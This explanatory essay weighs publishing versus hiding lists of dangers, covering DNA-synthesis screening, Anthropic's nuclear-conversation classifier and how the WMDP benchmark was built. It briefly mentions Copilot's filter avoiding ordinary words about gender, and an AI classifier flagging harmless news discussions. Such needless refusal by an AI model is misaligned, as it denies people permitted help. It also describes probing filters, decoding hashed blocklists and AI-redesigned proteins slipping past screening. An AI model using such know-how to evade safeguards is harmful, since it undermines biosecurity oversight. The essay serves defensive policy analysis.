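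Bostrom distinguishes several forms of information hazard. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details, such as using fission to make a bomb. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to information that is already public. There are countless ways to do harm, so an attacker faces what Bostrom calls "a vast search task", and a list of the most serious dangers shortens the search.

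Suppose there are 1,000 conceivable ways to cause some kind of damage, ten of them would work, and an attacker tries them in random order. The table shows how much each list would help the attacker, assuming the list includes all ten working methods.

| What the authorities publish | Candidates left | Average attempts until one works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1,000 | 91 |
| A broad category | 300 | 27 |
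| Fifty names | 50 | 5 |
| The fifty names mixed with 150 harmless ones | 200 | 18 |
| The fifty names, ranked with a working one first | 50 | 1 |

The benefit also depends on what the attacker already knows. An attacker with 40 candidates from a textbook, eight of which work, would need about five attempts to find one anyway, so the fifty names would save no time.

Some lists include exact signatures as well as names. Signatures are the patterns a filter looks for, such as particular stretches of DNA. A published signature is a data hazard as well as an attention hazard, because it may contain part of the dangerous material and it shows an attacker what the filter would miss.

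Bostrom offers an argument and doesn't try to establish how common or serious these harms are. He also warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire. His example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Withholding a list, like government silence, can therefore create an attention hazard too.

### Lists that have to be public

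Governments restrict who may hold or export certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, and they publish lists of them. The United States has a list of "select agents", and the Australia Group, an informal association of countries that coordinate their export controls, maintains another. Secret lists would hardly work, because laboratories need to know which agents to register and exporters need to know which ones require a licence.

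Most of the names on the list are well-known causes of disease, so an attacker would learn little more from it than from a textbook. A refusal based on a public list also reveals nothing, because anyone could have predicted it.

Authorities can publish a list of hazards while limiting access to sensitive information about the facilities that handle them. Australia does this for its "security sensitive biological agents". Under the Australian CDC's *SSBA Guideline 11* (2026), even an officer enforcing other regulations needs the facility's approval to see the sensitive information. If the officer asks for copies of documents, the facility should first consider whether it can remove identifying details.

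Public lists are harder to defend for threats that few people have noticed. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024) point out in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* that one research programme already publishes a list of viruses ranked by threat level. They would prefer not to make emerging threats more credible by adding them to a public list. A new name on a list that has hardly changed for years will also probably attract more interest than all the old names together. Officials could add names in batches to hide which one prompted the update, but the most urgent additions would then have to wait.

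### Can a guide to secrets give them away?

Officials use a classification guide to determine which facts about a subject are secret, how secret they are and for how long. Without one, two officials might classify the same fact differently, and anyone who compared their decisions could learn from the difference.

A badly worded guide would contain the secrets it was meant to protect. Suppose a new drone can fly 900 kilometres. An entry that lists "the range of 900 kilometres" as secret would reveal the range to anyone who obtained the guide. Listing only "the range" avoids this, and officials could have written that entry before the drone flew. It passes the test for hazard rules because its wording would be the same whatever the range was.

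Even well-worded entries show which details matter. If the guide protects the drone's engine noise but not its paint, a reader might guess that the drone is unusually quiet. Each clue is weak, but a guide may contain hundreds. So agencies often restrict the guides themselves, and some of the US Department of Energy's guides to nuclear weapons are classified.

The department also publishes the opposite kind of list, of nuclear facts it has declassified since 1946. Staff and outside scientists can use it to check what they may discuss. A claim's absence from the list is only weak evidence that it is secret, because the claim might be false, or nobody may have asked for a decision on it.

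### A hazard list that nobody can read

Many companies make DNA to order for researchers. They can compare each order with a database of hazards to keep dangerous sequences from the wrong customers. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which accounts for an estimated 80% of the world's DNA synthesis, do this voluntarily. But if attackers could read the database, they would learn which sequences the companies screen for, and customers don't want to send their own sequences to an outside service because those sequences may be trade secrets.

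Baum and colleagues designed a free screening system, SecureDNA, that keeps both the DNA orders and the list of hazards private. The DNA company's software cuts an order into short overlapping pieces and disguises each piece with a random value. Separate computers called keyservers apply a secret key to the disguised pieces, which they can't read. The company's software removes the disguise, leaving a hash for each piece, and sends the hashes to the database. The database, which contains only hashes of hazardous pieces, reports any matches.

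Outsiders could decode ordinary hashes by testing guesses, as they did with Copilot's list of banned words. In SecureDNA, nobody can compute a hash without the keyservers, which limit how many requests they process. The designers also split the key among several keyservers and change it regularly. In their example, an intruder would have to break into three of five keyservers between key changes.

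As a result, nobody holds the complete list in readable form. A scientist who notices a new threat can add it without telling the people who run the database or the keyservers what it is. In 2024, however, every hazard in the database was already public, so the tests did not show that the system could keep a new threat secret. They did show that it could screen orders quickly and privately.

Encryption also can't hide an entry from someone who orders the sequence, because a denial shows that something in the order matched. Baum and colleagues tested the system on more than 67 million base pairs of DNA from real customer orders. It denied 0.41% of the genes, and every denied gene was closely related to a listed hazard. This precision is good for honest customers, but it would also make a denial strong evidence that an order matched a secret hazard. The system explains denials that involve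 public hazards, but it couldn't explain a denial involving a secret hazard without revealing the hazard.

SecureDNA's main protections against probing are limits on requests and a record of each certificate holder's matches, which can reveal unusual patterns. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025) found weaknesses in the protocols that could undermine those limits.

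An unreadable list is also hard to challenge. If a scientist added a harmless sequence by mistake, a laboratory that needed that sequence would be refused without a useful explanation. SecureDNA reduces this risk by comparing proposed entries with public gene databases and removing pieces that also occur in harmless organisms. In the tests, about two-thirds of the genes that matched anything did so only because the researchers had kept these shared pieces on the list for analysis.

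Laboratories with permission to work on a listed hazard can get an exemption token from their biosafety officer. The token lets them order that hazard but not others. When someone uses it, the system notifies the head of the laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's legal contact.

### Who should see how a screen failed?

Testing a screening system may produce a different kind of hazard list, a record of what the system misses. Wittmann and colleagues (2025) produced such a record in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, after using AI to redesign known dangerous proteins on a computer. According to heise online's *Study*, they submitted more than 75,000 variants to four commercial screening systems, which sometimes failed to recognise them.

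Publishing the full details would have helped attackers, but the companies would have remained unaware of the problem if nothing had been published. The researchers followed the practice for newly discovered software flaws, which is to keep a flaw confidential until a repair is ready. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes ten months of confidential work with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and others to find the weaknesses and improve the software. The researchers' paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025, after the companies had widely adopted the improvements.

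The researchers consulted officials and experts about what to do with the data and code. Some wanted everything published so that other scientists could reproduce the work, and others wanted more restraint. The researchers divided the material into tiers by how dangerous it was and gave it to IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit. Applicants for access have to explain who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. An expert committee reviews each request, and successful applicants sign agreements that include a promise of confidentiality.

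IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides, and another organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. An endowment pays for the work. Microsoft believes this is the first time a leading scientific journal has formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard.

The main weakness of tiered access is that approved people may receive copies. Suppose 50 people have a copy and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is 22% in the first year and 92% over ten years. Tiered access therefore works best for information that should become less dangerous with time, such as details of a repaired flaw.

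Keeping the dangerous material on a server, where users can query it but not copy it, avoids part of this problem. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, propose tiers for the tools as well as the data, and note that managed access also provides a basis for overseeing users. It is less clear how much material the tiers should cover. Yassif, a biosecurity specialist at the non-profit NTI, asks whether restrictions on biological data should cover only human pathogens or extend further, and argues that the answer can't be all or nothing.

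### What do AI companies disclose?

AI companies find it harder to detect dangerous questions about nuclear weapons because the people who know best which questions are dangerous can't reveal everything they know. Anthropic worked on this problem with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. After its staff had spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic.

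Anthropic used the indicators to build a classifier. It couldn't give the NNSA its users' private conversations for testing, so it generated artificial ones, and the NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and its overall accuracy was 96.2%.

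Those figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, so only about 80 were harmless if the total was close to 300. Zero errors on 80 harmless prompts is compatible with a true error rate of almost 4%. In real use, where harmless conversations are far more common than harmful ones, the classifier did make mistakes. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, it flagged conversations in which people were only discussing the news. A second system that reviewed several flagged conversations together correctly classified them as harmless.

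In 2025, Anthropic described this classifier as monitoring a percentage of Claude's traffic, not blocking replies. Someone probing it would therefore have seen no reaction to learn from, but a user couldn't have corrected a mistake either.

The indicators remain private, although Anthropic offered to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies. The forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page warns that publications on AI and nuclear threats can create "information and attention hazards", so experts review them before release. The forum does publish general descriptions of risk. For example, its *Research Update* (2026) discusses the possibility that AI could help people overcome barriers to acquiring nuclear materials or sabotaging nuclear facilities. Such descriptions give attackers little help, since a newspaper reader could have named the same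 risks.

Most hazard categories that AI companies publish are similarly broad. They show which subjects a company restricts and sometimes, as with Anthropic's list for cybersecurity, how it separates prohibited uses from risky but legitimate ones. They usually don't include the private examples that shaped a filter, the score at which it blocks a message, or the specific items that most worry specialists.

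### How did WMDP's makers choose their questions?

WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, had to be more specific than a list of hazards. It was meant to let any researcher measure what a model knows, and a public test of this kind includes the correct answers. A careless question could therefore have given an attacker the right answer, whereas a model's refusal would give at most a hint.

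*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) consists of questions about knowledge close to the dangerous kind. They cover earlier research that a dangerous project would build on, neighbouring topics, and single components of something that is dangerous only when complete. A model that does badly on these questions probably lacks the more dangerous knowledge too, but a high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous, because it may be unable to put the pieces together.

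The researchers then removed questions that seemed too sensitive, dropping any question as soon as a specialist flagged it. For biology and chemistry, where specialists had the most concerns, two more experts checked every question. Lawyers helped the researchers check that publication complied with US export controls.

This process removed 122 biology questions, which the researchers kept as a private test. Two models scored similarly on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a public test can stand in for a more dangerous private one.

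The first version of the test had 4,157 questions and the final one 3,668. According to the project's notes, copied by the software directory Ecosyste.ms, the makers cut some cybersecurity questions for being too long and some biology questions for not being hazardous enough. They also thanked people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI for help. Outsiders could hardly have suggested such corrections if the test had been secret.

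The makers were more cautious with a collection of biology papers that developers can use for unlearning, and researchers have to request it separately. This makes sense as a precaution against an attention hazard. The papers came from PubMed, a public index of medical research, so each one is easy to find, but the collection shows which ones specialists consider relevant to weapons.

### What would be lost if every list were secret?

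Secrecy makes it harder to agree on common standards. If each DNA company had its own private list, a customer refused by one could try another, and a regulator would struggle to tell whether any of them was screening orders properly. SecureDNA solves part of this problem without publishing the list, by giving each company a signed and dated record of which version of the database it used.

Secret lists also get less outside testing. Li and colleagues made WMDP public partly because AI companies' private tests covered few risks and gave other researchers little to work with. Tiered access admits only the outside experts the committee approves, and a newcomer with a good idea may find it harder to qualify than a well-known professor.

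Mistakes that affect honest users may last longer when the blocking rule is secret, because the people who know that a blocked term is routine in their work are often outside the organisation that blocked it. One example is the fashion worker who found that Copilot avoided ordinary words about gender. Accountability also requires openness, because a government or company could put a political subject on a secret list and call it a safety measure.

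Publishing broad categories addresses much of the concern about accountability, because people can object to "elections" appearing on a list of forbidden subjects without seeing the exact phrases that trigger a filter. Testing whether the filter catches the right phrases requires those details, so it is better left to approved testers who have access to them. Encryption is useful when many companies need to apply a list but few people need to read it.

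Decoy entries have narrower uses. The extra elements that wartime censors listed alongside uranium burdened American editors very little, but a law that restricted 150 harmless microbes to hide fifty dangerous ones would greatly burden laboratories. Decoys also have to fool an expert. If an attacker could recognise 120 of the 150 harmless names in the earlier example, the average number of attempts would fall from 18 to about seven.

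### Has a list ever helped an attacker?

No public source appears to document an attack that succeeded because someone had published a list of hazards. The closest evidence concerns public warnings. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a leader of al-Qaeda's ally Egyptian Islamic Jihad, wrote that the group had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about how easy such weapons were to make. The journalist Alan Cullison later found the memo on a computer he had bought in Kabul.

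The memo is good evidence that attention hazards can be real. It doesn't show that the warnings made an attack possible, and al-Qaeda isn't known to have produced a working biological weapon. The warnings also led governments to strengthen their defences, so even in this case it's hard to say whether silence would have been safer.

The lack of other examples is only modestly reassuring, because few groups have tried to make such weapons, attackers seldom explain where they got their ideas, and governments may keep what they learn from captured documents secret. Researchers could measure the effect safely with a harmless substitute. For instance, they could hide a flaw in a large program and ask several teams to find it, giving only some of them a list of the components that most worried the programmers.
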